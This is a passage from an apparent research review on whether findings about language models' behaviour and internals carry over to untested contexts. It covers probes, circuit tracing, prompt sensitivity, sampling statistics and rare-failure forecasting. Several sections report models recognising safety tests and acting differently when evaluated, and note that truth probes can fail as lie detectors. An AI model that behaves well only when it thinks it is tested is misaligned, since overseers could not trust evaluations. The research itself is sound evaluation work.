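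This is a good reason to study agents at work, but it doesn't show that the findings will carry over to other settings. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* itself reviews studies in which models' strategic decisions changed with the context. It argues that interpretability is incomplete, and it presents the behavioural programme as a complement to interpretability.

### Attributing behaviour to a layer

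*A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and Sun, 2026) proposes a way to decide which kind of explanation a behaviour needs, based on two layers. The foundational layer, which includes the model's architecture, memory, attention and representations, limits what the agent can do. The modulation layer includes the agent's role, its objectives, the people and agents it interacts with, and the rules it works under. A pattern that persists when researchers change prompts and roles probably comes from the foundational layer, while one that shifts probably comes from the modulation layer.

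For example, suppose a medical assistant gives worse advice about one group of patients. If it does so in every role and under every prompt, the model may represent those patients poorly, and a new system prompt is unlikely to help. If it does so only when a hospital tells it to keep answers short, changing that instruction might be enough. Zhang, Zhang and Sun warn that safer outputs can hide an unrepaired problem in the foundational layer.

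By this rule, the broad ranking of outcomes in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* belongs to the foundational layer, because it hardly changed across five contexts. The gap between the Global North and South on subjective traits belongs at least partly to the modulation layer. But a pattern that holds in five contexts may not hold in a sixth, so the classification depends on which contexts researchers have tested.

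The two layers also don't match the division between a model's weights and its context. Zhang, Zhang and Sun place reinforcement learning from human feedback mainly in the modulation layer, although it changes the weights. When behaviour shifts with the role, the model's internal representations may shift too. The rule is a sensible way to sort behaviours by stability, but researchers still have to look inside the model to find out where a behaviour comes from.

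### Do different networks learn the same things?

In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that separately trained networks develop similar features and circuits. They called this universality and presented it as speculative. Their examples came from image classifiers, several of which contained similar detectors for curves. If the hypothesis is right, researchers won't have to study every new model from scratch.

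Later work has often compared whole representations instead of single circuits. The activations of two models don't correspond number by number, so researchers can compare how each model arranges the same inputs, such as whether "wolf" lies closer to "dog" than to "car" in both. According to Simon and colleagues, this kind of similarity grows as models improve. However, two models could arrange inputs similarly and still compute different things from them. The similarity can also be partial, as it was for the persona dimensions in *The Assistant Axis*.

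Even if all models had the same circuits, they might still use different ones in different contexts. Two copies of one model have identical circuits, for example, but both might use one circuit when writing news and another when writing a vlog.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. The training data fitted two rules equally well. One rule accepts any string with as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The other also requires the parentheses to nest properly, so that none closes before its partner opens. The new test strings all had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but were not properly nested.

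| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule | Kind of string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Accept | Accept | Accept | Familiar |
| `(()))` | Reject | Reject | Accept | Familiar |
| `())(` | Accept | Reject | Accept | New |
| `)(` | Accept | Reject | Reject | New |

All the networks classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but on the new strings they fell into three groups. Some counted the parentheses, some checked the nesting, and a few accepted any string that started with an opening parenthesis. The last group can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it wrongly accepts half of the ones that should be rejected. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

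This counts against a strong version of universality, since networks trained on the same data and with almost the same design learned different rules. It is still compatible with a weaker version, because the 270 networks learned only about three rules among them.

### Predicting a rule from attention

Li and colleagues then tried to predict each network's rule using only its internals on familiar strings. They looked at attention heads, which determine how much a transformer draws on each earlier position in the text. Some heads identified the positions where more parentheses had closed than opened, which the nesting rule depends on detecting. Networks with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings. One-layer networks had no such heads and never learned the rule.

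Only some of these heads helped carry out the nesting rule. Li and colleagues forced all the heads in a network to spread their attention evenly, which erases the pattern. Networks whose heads always attended to the violations then followed the rule less often. But networks with a more common type of head, which attended to violations only if the string ended in one, followed it more often. Heads of this second type had therefore been working against the rule, even though their presence predicted that a network would follow it.

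These heads are like the barometer in Woodward's example. Li and colleagues argue that such predictions are still valuable, and compare them to correlational studies in genetics. They found a similar result in 79 small language models that turned statements into questions. Heads that focused on the main clause's auxiliary verb predicted which models would move the right verb in unfamiliar sentences, but removing this attention pattern left the behaviour essentially unchanged.

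A quarter of the heads of the second type switched to attending to violations on the new strings. Erasing the attention patterns reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on familiar strings but had large effects on new ones, and the correlation between the effects on familiar and new strings was just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits may compensate for the erased patterns on familiar data but fail elsewhere. Someone who tested a component only on familiar prompts could therefore wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter in other contexts.

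Examining the internals helped here, because accuracy on familiar strings could not separate the networks. But the last two strings in the table distinguish the three rules, so anyone who can test the networks on new strings would not need to examine attention. The method is more useful when nobody can test the model in the new context, or when nobody knows what that context will be. It also relied on comparing many networks trained for the same task, and no developer will train 270 versions of a frontier model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that individual heads probably matter less in larger models and that interpretable structure is harder to find outside artificial tasks.

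### One graph for each prompt

Anthropic has developed a method for tracing computations in much larger models. *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025) describes how researchers train a more interpretable component to imitate parts of a model, then replace those parts with it. They use this replacement model to trace the steps from a prompt to the output, and draw the steps as an attribution graph. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model then used in commercial products.

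Each graph explains the response to one prompt, so a collection of them is even more closely tied to context than the utilities in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, where one set of constants covered every question asked within a context. To turn the graphs into a general theory, researchers would have to say which parts recur and predict part of the graph for a prompt they haven't traced.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Willison, 2025) notes that a model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages, which is some evidence that parts of a model's internals generalise across different wording. However, translation leaves the task unchanged, and behaviour can also be stable under translation, as GPT-4o's utilities were. To show that circuits are more stable than behaviour, researchers would need to find a context in which the answers change but the circuit stays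 the same, and identify the input to the circuit that accounts for the difference.

### A direction for truth

Researchers often use a probe, a simple formula that measures a property from a model's activations. A probe that could detect whether a model represents a statement as true might reveal when the model is lying. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a probe still measures the same property as a conversation goes on.

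They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and recorded its activations as it processed each possible answer. A logistic regression then found a direction in the activations that separated true answers from false ones. To measure the separation in a new context, they added up the differences over all the questions:

margin = Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)]

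Here φ is the probe's score in log-odds. If the true answer scores 3 and the false answer scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores change to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3, and the probe now labels the false answer as true.

The first test used a prompt announcing that it was "opposite day", followed by two examples of wrong answers. The margin became negative, but the probe may simply have been detecting the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to detect something that stayed the same in both.

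They used this probe on two longer conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Other models had written the text, and Gemma only processed it as if it were its own conversation. The margin stayed positive for general questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. Gemma's answers changed in much the same way, as the table shows.

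| Questions about | Correct with no conversation | Correct on opposite day | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 12% | 95% | 95% |
| What the model is | 90% | 27% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 46% | 36% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |

In the contexts where the model's answers were least reliable, the probe would have misled anyone relying on it to detect falsehoods. Including opposite day in the training data protected the probe against that change but not the next one. Any probe has this problem because nobody can include every context in its training data.

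When Gemma processed an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth with each speaker. It changed much less after science fiction stories, even one about a language model that becomes conscious. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think that the representations change with the role the model is playing, and that its underlying knowledge probably stays the same.

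If they are right, the direction may consistently represent something other than truth, such as what the current speaker would accept as true. A believer in chakras can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum, which would explain why only some questions flipped. This would be a context-variable law with the speaker's outlook as its input. To test it, researchers could write down in advance what a new character believes, then check whether the probe's scores match those beliefs on questions they haven't used.

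The instability appeared in more than one model. Qwen3 14B showed the same reversal on opposite day, although Lampinen and colleagues couldn't use it for the longer conversations because it answered those questions unreliably from the start. Within the Gemma family, the 12B model changed somewhat less than the 27B model, and the 4B model hardly changed. Different models may therefore share a tendency to reorganise their representations. If so, this universality would make the problem more widespread. However, the experiments covered only a few conversations and don't establish that the direction causes the answers.

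### The same push, a different effect

Steering seems to offer a better test of causes, because researchers change the activations and observe what happens. But Lampinen and colleagues found that in some conversations, steering along the same direction had opposite effects at different points.

This limits Bigelow and colleagues' equation, which uses a constant, a, to convert steering strength into log-odds. If the same steering makes an answer more likely early in a conversation and less likely later, a must change sign. The two results are compatible because they concern different concepts and kinds of prompt, but the equation then needs a rule for how a depends on context.

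Li and colleagues point to similar results for the features that sparse autoencoders find. Features that affect a model's behaviour on one kind of data may have no such effect on another. The features they find also depend heavily on the data and the training run, so two autoencoders trained on the same data can find different ones. Some of the failures attributed to a model's internals may therefore come from the tools. A probe or autoencoder is itself a statistical model fitted to a limited set of prompts, so it can fail in new contexts for the same reasons as a behavioural formula.

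### A shared workspace

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe a more promising candidate for a general structure. Their idea comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once. We can report this part and reason with it, while the rest goes on unnoticed. They found a similar division in Claude models, but take no position on whether the models have experiences.

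Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures which words an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later. At each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in the activations h at one position t would affect the final layer at that position and every later one, t′. They then averaged the results over positions and over 1,000 varied prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

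Multiplying an activation by this matrix, then applying the model's usual conversion from final activations to words, produces a ranked list of words. In a single prompt, an activation might lead to a word for reasons specific to that prompt. Averaging across prompts keeps the effects that are common to them, so each layer has one matrix for all contexts.

The lists often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the response. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, "orange" topped the list at several layers. When it had to think about 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared at earlier layers and "seven" at later ones.

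To test whether these representations have causal effects, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the direction for its choice, such as soccer, with the direction for another item, such as rugby. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

They also obtained a separate vector for each concept from prompts that asked the model to talk about it, and split each vector into two parts. The part that a few J-lens directions could reproduce made up about 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping this part succeeded in 59% of trials. Swapping the other part, scaled to the same size, succeeded in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers also kept the concept out of the J-lens directions at later layers.

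The contents of the workspace depend heavily on context, even when the text is the same. In one test, the model read one of two questions, then a passage about past events. The word "past" appeared in the lists when the question was about the time of the events, but not when it was about which word came next, although the model still chose a word in the right tense. The lens is therefore a candidate for a context-variable law in which the relation between directions and words stays fixed while the task determines which directions are active.

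This law would cover only part of a model's behaviour. When these representations are suppressed, a model can still write fluently and draw many simple inferences, but it performs poorly on more complex reasoning. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their main results in three Claude models, and *J-Space*, an explanatory article, reproduces a small example on an open model. A systematic comparison of models from different developers would provide stronger evidence of universality.

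They also found that words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the workspace during certain safety tests, which suggests that the model had recognised the test. Removing these representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. A researcher who saw only the model's answers might expect the same good behaviour in real use. The internals give a reason to doubt this, and they show which feature of the context made the difference.

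The workspace account also led to a successful prediction. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say if interrupted should change how it behaves when uninterrupted. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the original, uninterrupted contexts, where it had received no such training. Removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data, because the account implied something about untrained contexts that was not obvious beforehand.

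A hard test would be to repeat the exchange of soccer and rugby late in a long role-play, like the conversations that reversed the truth probe. The matrix is an average over 1,000 prompts, so it could be a poor guide to an unusual one. If the exchange still worked, the J-lens directions would be more stable than the truth direction.

### Predicting mistakes on altered prompts

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) suggests that internals could help predict behaviour on unfamiliar data, but says that detecting failures of generalisation remains a significant challenge. Huang and colleagues compared internal and output-based methods on a version of this challenge. They tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly after changes to the prompt that should have made no difference.

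One of their five tasks was to say whether an item's price lies between two others. Earlier research had found that models solve it by checking the price against each bound, and had located the activations that carry the results. Huang and colleagues used this knowledge in a method they call counterfactual simulation:

1. They run the model on a new prompt, for example one with prices in lira instead of dollars, and record the activations that should carry the result of a check.
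2. They insert these activations into a run on a dollar prompt that the model answers correctly.
3. They see whether the answer to the dollar prompt changes as the known algorithm implies.
4. They repeat this with other dollar prompts and use the rate of success as a score.

If the model processed the lira prompt in its usual way, the transplanted activations should work. If they don't, the model's answer to that prompt is more likely to be wrong.

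Huang and colleagues compared this method with probes trained to recognise correct answers and with the model's confidence, which is the probability the model gives to the words of its answer. They fitted every method on the original prompts only. Each score in the next table is the probability that a method ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. The confidence column shows the best of four versions of the confidence measure.

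| Task and change | Accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe at the end of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Working out which person a sentence refers to, names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
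| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 97%, 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 altered settings. Its lead was large where researchers understood the algorithm well, as with prices, and small for the exam, which mixes subjects as different as law and algebra. In the last row, the difference between its score and that of confidence is within the margin of error. The result also depends on how researchers judge the transplant. When they compared only the first words of the output instead of extracting the answer, counterfactual simulation's score for prices in a new currency fell to 0.62, no better than confidence.

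Not all internal evidence generalises equally well, and the probes were much more fragile than the model's behaviour. On the original price prompts, the probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.955. Changing the currency lowered the model's accuracy by only five percentage points but reduced the probe's score to 0.63, a loss of almost three quarters of its advantage over guessing. For the task about people in a sentence, rewording the prompt reduced the same kind of probe's score from 0.82 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing.

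Li and colleagues found that a component could predict which rule a network had learned without supporting that rule, while Huang and colleagues found that features with a causal role were the most reliable predictors. The two studies predicted different things. Li and colleagues compared many networks, where a by-product of learning a rule can help identify it. Huang and colleagues compared prompts within one model, where it matters whether the usual mechanism is working on a given prompt.

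Huang and colleagues mostly made changes that left the task the same, so their study doesn't cover a new persona or deployment context. Their method predicts only whether an answer is correct, so it can't be applied to questions of taste. It also has to run the model on the new prompt. This isn't a drawback for judging whether an answer is right, because the answer alone doesn't reveal that. But to find out what a model will choose, it would usually be easier to let the model finish and read its choice.

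### A fairer contest

Confidence is also a weak baseline, because it is a single number from the model's output and not a theory of behaviour. A stronger baseline is Smolin and Wilder's formula, which uses a probability the model gives in response to one prompt to predict its decision in another. Researchers could compare an internal method with this formula by starting both from the same prompt, a request for the probability that a patient has kidney disease. The behavioural method would use the model's answer, and the internal method would use a probe that estimates a degree of belief from the activations. Each would then predict whether the model screens the patient under an instruction new to both methods.

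Smolin and Wilder's 1,500 cases and 16 prompts would provide 24,000 responses per model, enough to hold out a subject and a way of framing the decision at the same time. The model would need open weights. As a check, the researchers should also fit a probe to the activations on the held-out prompt itself and report its results separately. A method that reads activations while the model is deciding may be a good monitor, but it doesn't show that an explanation carries over to another context.

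For the most capable models, stated probabilities already predict decisions so well that a probe could add little. Comparing the two methods would be more informative where a model's decisions might not match its statements. Researchers could ask the same questions after a long role-play, or inside a news article or a vlog script, and fit both methods without any data from these contexts. If the probe predicted the decisions better than the stated probabilities did, the activations would contain a more stable belief than the answers. If both methods failed by the same amount, as the reversals in Gemma suggest they might, looking inside the model would not have removed the dependence on context.

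## How far a result can be generalised to contexts nobody tested

Researchers who study a model's answers or activations collect data in a limited number of contexts and usually want to draw conclusions about many more. How far their results generalise depends less on the number of responses than on how many contexts the researchers tested and how they chose them.

### A thousand answers from one prompt

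Suppose researchers rate a model's responses for caution on a scale from 0 to 100 and want to know its average caution across all the contexts in which people use it. If they draw K contexts at random and collect n independent responses in each, the variance of their estimate is

σ²(between)/K + σ²(within)/(Kn)

Here σ(between) is the standard deviation of the contexts' true averages, and σ(within) is the standard deviation of the responses within a context. The standard error is the square root of the sum. Collecting more responses from the same contexts shrinks only the second term.

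The table shows what 1,000 responses can achieve if σ(between) is 10 points and σ(within) is 30.

| Contexts | Responses in each | Between-context term | Within-context term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.9 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 200 | 20 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 50 | 5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Researchers who tested only one context would not notice the problem. They would calculate a standard error of 0.95 from the variation among the responses and report a 95% interval of about 1.9 points either side of their average. That interval is right for the context they tested, but if the contexts' averages follow a normal distribution, it would contain the average across contexts only about 15% of the time.

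Making the responses more repeatable hardly reduces the standard error. At a sampling temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the within-context term nearly vanishes, but the standard error for one context only falls from 10.04 to 10. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) warns that the settings with the highest reliability may be the least representative of ordinary use.

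Psychologists have long known about this problem. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites Clark's 1973 argument that experimenters should treat their stimuli as a sample. If 200 people read the same ten sad stories, the results are strong evidence about those stories but much weaker evidence about sad stories in general. In *The generalizability crisis* (2020), the psychologist Tal Yarkoni argues that researchers still routinely model participants as a random sample from a larger population but rarely do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly want to generalise over them. This can greatly increase the false positive rate.

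The mistake is easier to make with language models because responses take so little effort to collect. Lin gives the example of a researcher who analyses 1,000 completions as if they came from 1,000 participants. The completions are independent draws from one model's distribution under one prompt, so they are the right sample for a claim about that model and prompt, but a sample of one for a claim about language models in general. The same formula applies to the general claim, with models in place of contexts.

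### Predicting the next context

The result in a new context can be hard to predict even when the average across contexts is known precisely. With 20 contexts tested, the researchers know the overall average to within about 2.4 points, but a new context will typically differ from that average by 10 points. The standard deviation of the prediction error is √(100 + 5.9), or about 10.3 points, and testing 1,000 contexts would only reduce it to about 10.

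To predict results in untested contexts more accurately, researchers need a rule that explains why contexts differ. If features such as formality and audience accounted for three quarters of the between-context variance, the remaining standard deviation would be 5 points, and the typical error would fall to a little over 5 points, plus some error from estimating the rule. A law that includes context variables can therefore predict more accurately than an average, even one whose standard error accounts for variation between contexts.

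Researchers also need many contexts to estimate how much contexts differ. If five randomly chosen contexts have averages with a standard deviation of 10, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 6 to 29. With 20 contexts, it runs from about 8 to 15. The five deployment contexts in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* were enough to show that context matters, but they give little information about how different a sixth would be.

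### Which contexts count?

The formula assumes researchers draw contexts at random from the population they care about. Pollsters can sample voters from an electoral roll, but nobody has a list of contexts, and researchers don't agree on what such a list should include. The population could be every conversation people have with a model this month, every application built on that model, or every prompt someone could write.

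A model's average score depends on how its uses are weighted. Suppose a model's average caution score is 40 in coding and 70 in medical advice. If 80% of conversations are about coding and the rest are about medical advice, the average conversation scores 46, but if the two uses count equally, the average is 55. Both averages are correct, but neither measures the model's caution in general. The mix of uses also changes as people find new ones, so this year's weights may be wrong next year.

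Hullman and colleagues define the target of a generalisation as the population of scenarios from which the researcher imagines the tested ones came. They discuss experiments in which language models stand in for people, but the same reasoning applies to experiments on the models themselves. One remedy they describe is to define a finite population, such as every combination of values for a few task parameters, and sample from it at random. Manning and Horton did this, using one part of their sample to find the prompts that best predicted people's behaviour and another to measure how accurate the predictions were. Because the population was known and the sample random, they could calculate a confidence interval for the accuracy across the whole population, even if the model had memorised some of the scenarios.

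Someone studying a model's caution could combine ten tasks, ten audiences, five system prompts and four levels of formality into 2,000 contexts, then test a random 50. The result would apply only to those 2,000 contexts. This population is artificial, but readers can see what it contains and argue for a different one.

Scenarios that were not randomly sampled may differ from untested ones in ways that affect the result. A model may have seen them in training, in which case it does better on them than it would elsewhere. Lin points out that items from the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire, appear word for word in text collected from the web. A model's steady answers to them may come from familiarity with the text rather than from a trait that would appear in other contexts.

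An average over many scenarios can also hide a kind of scenario where the result fails. Hullman and colleagues discuss a comparison by Cui and colleagues in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 experiments on people. For studies of sensitive topics such as race and gender, the rate dropped from 77% to 42%. The 42% figure is the relevant one for anyone planning to simulate a study of race, and it can't be derived from the overall average.

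Small errors can also distort a result if they vary with the thing under study. Suppose a theory overestimates a model's caution by 2 points in news articles and underestimates it by 2 points in vlogs. Its average error is zero, but its estimate of the difference between the two is off by 4 points. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which labels that were 90% accurate produced a regression estimate with a bias of roughly 30%. The 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. High accuracy across contexts is therefore not enough to support a claim about how contexts differ.

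### Wording, formatting and scoring

A population of contexts has to include different ways of presenting the same task, because presentation strongly affects some models' behaviour. Lin cites work by Sclar and colleagues (2024) and others in which extra spaces, different punctuation or a new order of examples changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. GPT models judging moral dilemmas seemed to prefer saving more lives over fewer and humans over animals. Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of these preferences.

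Figures like these are usually maximums. The 76 points are the worst case among many formats, and an average user may see a much smaller change. In the country rankings, for example, paraphrasing had changed little. Relative figures can also mislead. Lin reports that small changes to a prompt shifted how often a model chose one moral category by as much as 164% of the baseline, which could mean a rise from 5% to 13% or from 30% to 79%.

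Some of the apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose the correct answer is B and a program accepts only responses that begin with "B". If a new format leads the model to write "The answer is B", its measured accuracy falls to zero even though its answer hasn't changed. Similarly, counterfactual simulation looked much worse on the price task when Huang and colleagues compared only the first words of the output.

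Lin describes several failures that may belong in this category. When models did badly on long versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, some researchers concluded that the models' reasoning had a basic limit. A later critique argued that some of the answers had exceeded the maximum output length, and that tests with a second puzzle had included impossible problems and marked the models as failing them. GPT-4 could tell what a character in a story probably knew when asked which possibility was more likely, but it wouldn't commit to an answer when asked directly.

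Better scoring can't explain everything, though. If a model clearly chooses one option under one label and the opposite option under another, its choice has changed. To deal with this, researchers can present every scenario with every set of labels and in every order, then average the results, as Mazeika and colleagues did for option order. Averaging removes format effects that push equally in both directions, but not a general tendency to agree, which has led some models to endorse both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert".

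### When a stable answer is a bad sign

A model's responses should stay the same across different wordings only if those wordings mean the same thing. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested scenarios in which changing a few words greatly changed the meaning.

Earlier research had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral judgements and people's across 464 scenarios. Schröder and colleagues wrote a second version of 30 of these scenarios. For example, they changed "shame" to "shave" in "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him". They asked 374 people to rate either the original or the changed scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and told them that surprising words were not errors. They gave four language models the same instructions. One of the models was Centaur,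 a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on about 10 million responses from psychology experiments.

| Rater | Correlation between original and changed versions | Average change in rating | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 2.20 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
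| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.80 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.6 on average) and disapproved of one to release rightfully convicted prisoners (−1.35). GPT-4o-mini rated the two campaigns almost the same, at 3.86 and 3.81. It rated closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito (−3.28) almost as negatively as closing it on an elderly neighbour (−3.47).

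GPT-4o-mini's results look much like those of a rater who ignores the changes. Such a rater's correlation with people on the new scenarios would be about 0.54, the correlation between people's old and new ratings. GPT-4o-mini's was 0.53. Llama and Centaur did somewhat better, so they must have responded to some of the changes. Centaur's extra training on human responses gave it no advantage over Llama.

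Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise to text with similar wording rather than similar meaning. The data support this well for the two GPT models but only partly for the other two, whose ratings moved about half as much as people's. In the first column, these two models did not differ significantly from people after correction for multiple tests, although a comparison of regression lines did show that they responded differently. Many of the changed scenarios are also so strange that people disagreed about them. All four models are now old, and more capable ones might pass the test.

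The experiment still shows how a large sample can mislead. The 464 scenarios gave a precise estimate of how closely the model agreed with people, but they were all of one kind. More scenarios of that kind would have made the estimate more precise without showing what would happen after a small change in meaning. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking models against human responses for every new application. This approach fits a theory tied to a context, and it is sensible until someone can predict which changes a model will miss.

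### What a score means and what an experiment shows

Lin argues that research on models needs two kinds of validity, which psychologists have mostly developed separately. Psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement, covers what a score means, for instance whether a model's answers to a questionnaire measure anything like anxiety. The theory of causal inference covers whether an experiment supports the conclusion that one thing caused another, and whether that conclusion holds in other settings. Stronger claims need more evidence. A researcher who uses a model to sort comments into positive and negative needs accurate and repeatable labels, while one who says the model has a personality needs evidence that its scores are related to other behaviour as expected.

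A low correlation between a model's preferences in two contexts can come from noise. If a measure has a reliability of 0.40, its correlation with anything else can't exceed √0.40, or about 0.63. If both measures are this unreliable, they will correlate at only about 0.40 even if they measure exactly the same thing. Researchers can test for noise by repeating the measurement within each context.

High reliability doesn't guarantee a meaningful score. Lin compares a questionnaire written for humans but given to a language model to a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which shows its maximum reading every time but doesn't measure the water's temperature.

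A causal effect measured with one prompt may not hold with another, because changing one detail can lead the model to infer that others have changed too. Gui and Toubia, whose work Lin describes, asked a model whether a customer would buy a product at various prices. When the price rose from $5 to $8, the model inferred other changes, including in competitors' prices. At first, the predicted chance of a purchase rose with the price, which is implausible. The measured effect combined the effect of the price itself with the effects of everything the model inferred from it, so the same price change could have a different effect in a prompt that already stated competitors' prices. Explaining the experiment to the model restored a plausible demand curve, but the explanation also changed the context.

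For these reasons, Lin thinks many causal claims should take the form "Under this exact wording, manipulation X affects output Y." A broader claim requires tests with other wordings, which Lin says researchers rarely run. Researchers who make the broader claim should have to run those tests, even if this may seem too strict for robust effects, because trying a few extra prompts takes little effort.

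### A test is also a context

Most findings about models come from tests, and a model may recognise them as tests. If it then behaves differently, the results will be biased, and a larger sample won't reduce the bias. Suppose a model is 15 points more cautious whenever it recognises a test, recognises 60% of tests, and never mistakes ordinary use for one. The tests will then overstate its caution in ordinary use by 9 points on average. Increasing the number of test contexts from 20 to 1,000 would reduce the standard error from 2.4 points to 1.0 and make researchers more confident in the result, but the average overstatement would still be 9 points.

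The model that inserted type hints only when it believed it was being evaluated shows that training can produce such a difference, though researchers created that one deliberately. It is harder to find out how often the difference occurs in other models. Counting the transcripts in which a model mentions being tested misses recognition that appears only in its activations, as it seemed to in Gurnee and colleagues' experiments on Claude models. Some of the mentions counted could also be harmless, since a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

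Researchers who measure whether a model recognises a test also need to measure how that recognition affects its behaviour. They can suppress the model's internal representations of the test, as Gurnee and colleagues did, and see whether its behaviour changes. But suppression puts the model in a different state from ordinary use, so the size of the change is only a rough guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use.

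Another approach would adapt what Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration. When language models stand in for people, researchers can collect a few human responses and many simulated ones, estimate the average difference between the two on the same questions, and use it to correct the simulated results. The same method could estimate a model's behaviour in ordinary use from its test results. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of 5,000 test requests. Researchers also take 400 requests from real use, 6% of which received harmful answers. When they rebuild these requests as tests, the model gives harmful answers to 3%. Adding the 3-point difference to the original 2% gives an estimate of 5% for real use.

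The correction has a standard error of up to about 1.5 points, nearly all of it due to the small number of real requests. It also relies on the difference being the same for the other 5,000 requests. Still, it would replace an unknown error with one that researchers can estimate, and they could check the correction on a second batch of real requests.

### When the model changes

A finding may also stop holding when developers replace the model. GPT-4 could respond quite differently to the same prompts in September than in March, and Lin concludes that evidence of reliability expires with each new version. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on the Big Five Inventory stayed stable for about four months, across two versions of the model, though researchers could only learn this by repeating the test.

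An unannounced model update can also produce a false result. If researchers test one prompt in March and another in April, they may mistake a difference between model versions for a difference between prompts. They can avoid this by alternating the prompts on the same days, or by using a stored copy of an open-weights model.

Model versions are hard to treat as one more level in the variance formula because there are few of them, each derives partly from the last, and developers change them for reasons that may directly affect the behaviour under study. If people complain that a model is too cautious, for example, the developer will probably make it less cautious. Testing every new version on the same randomly chosen contexts would at least show which findings last, and allow an estimate of the half-life that Cronbach attributed to generalisations. It would also show whether a relation between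 features of the context and behaviour survives an update even if its constants change.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Developers often care more about rare failures than about averages. A model may behave well on 1,000 test queries and fail on one of the millions it receives in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting such failures. It is one of the few attempts to use a law to extrapolate from a small sample to a much larger one.

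Researchers start from the probability p that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. Even if all 1,000 test responses are harmless, p may be 1 in 10,000 for one query and 1 in 1,000 for another, and these differences help predict what will happen on future queries. Researchers can calculate p directly from the model's token probabilities when the output has fixed wording, but for a more general kind of behaviour they have to sample many responses to each query.

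Next, they convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow one of these, the Gumbel form. The logarithm of the share of queries with a score above ψ is then close to a straight line, aψ + b, where a is negative. A share of 1/n corresponds to the highest score we should expect among about n queries, so

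log(1/n) = aψ(n) + b, and therefore ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

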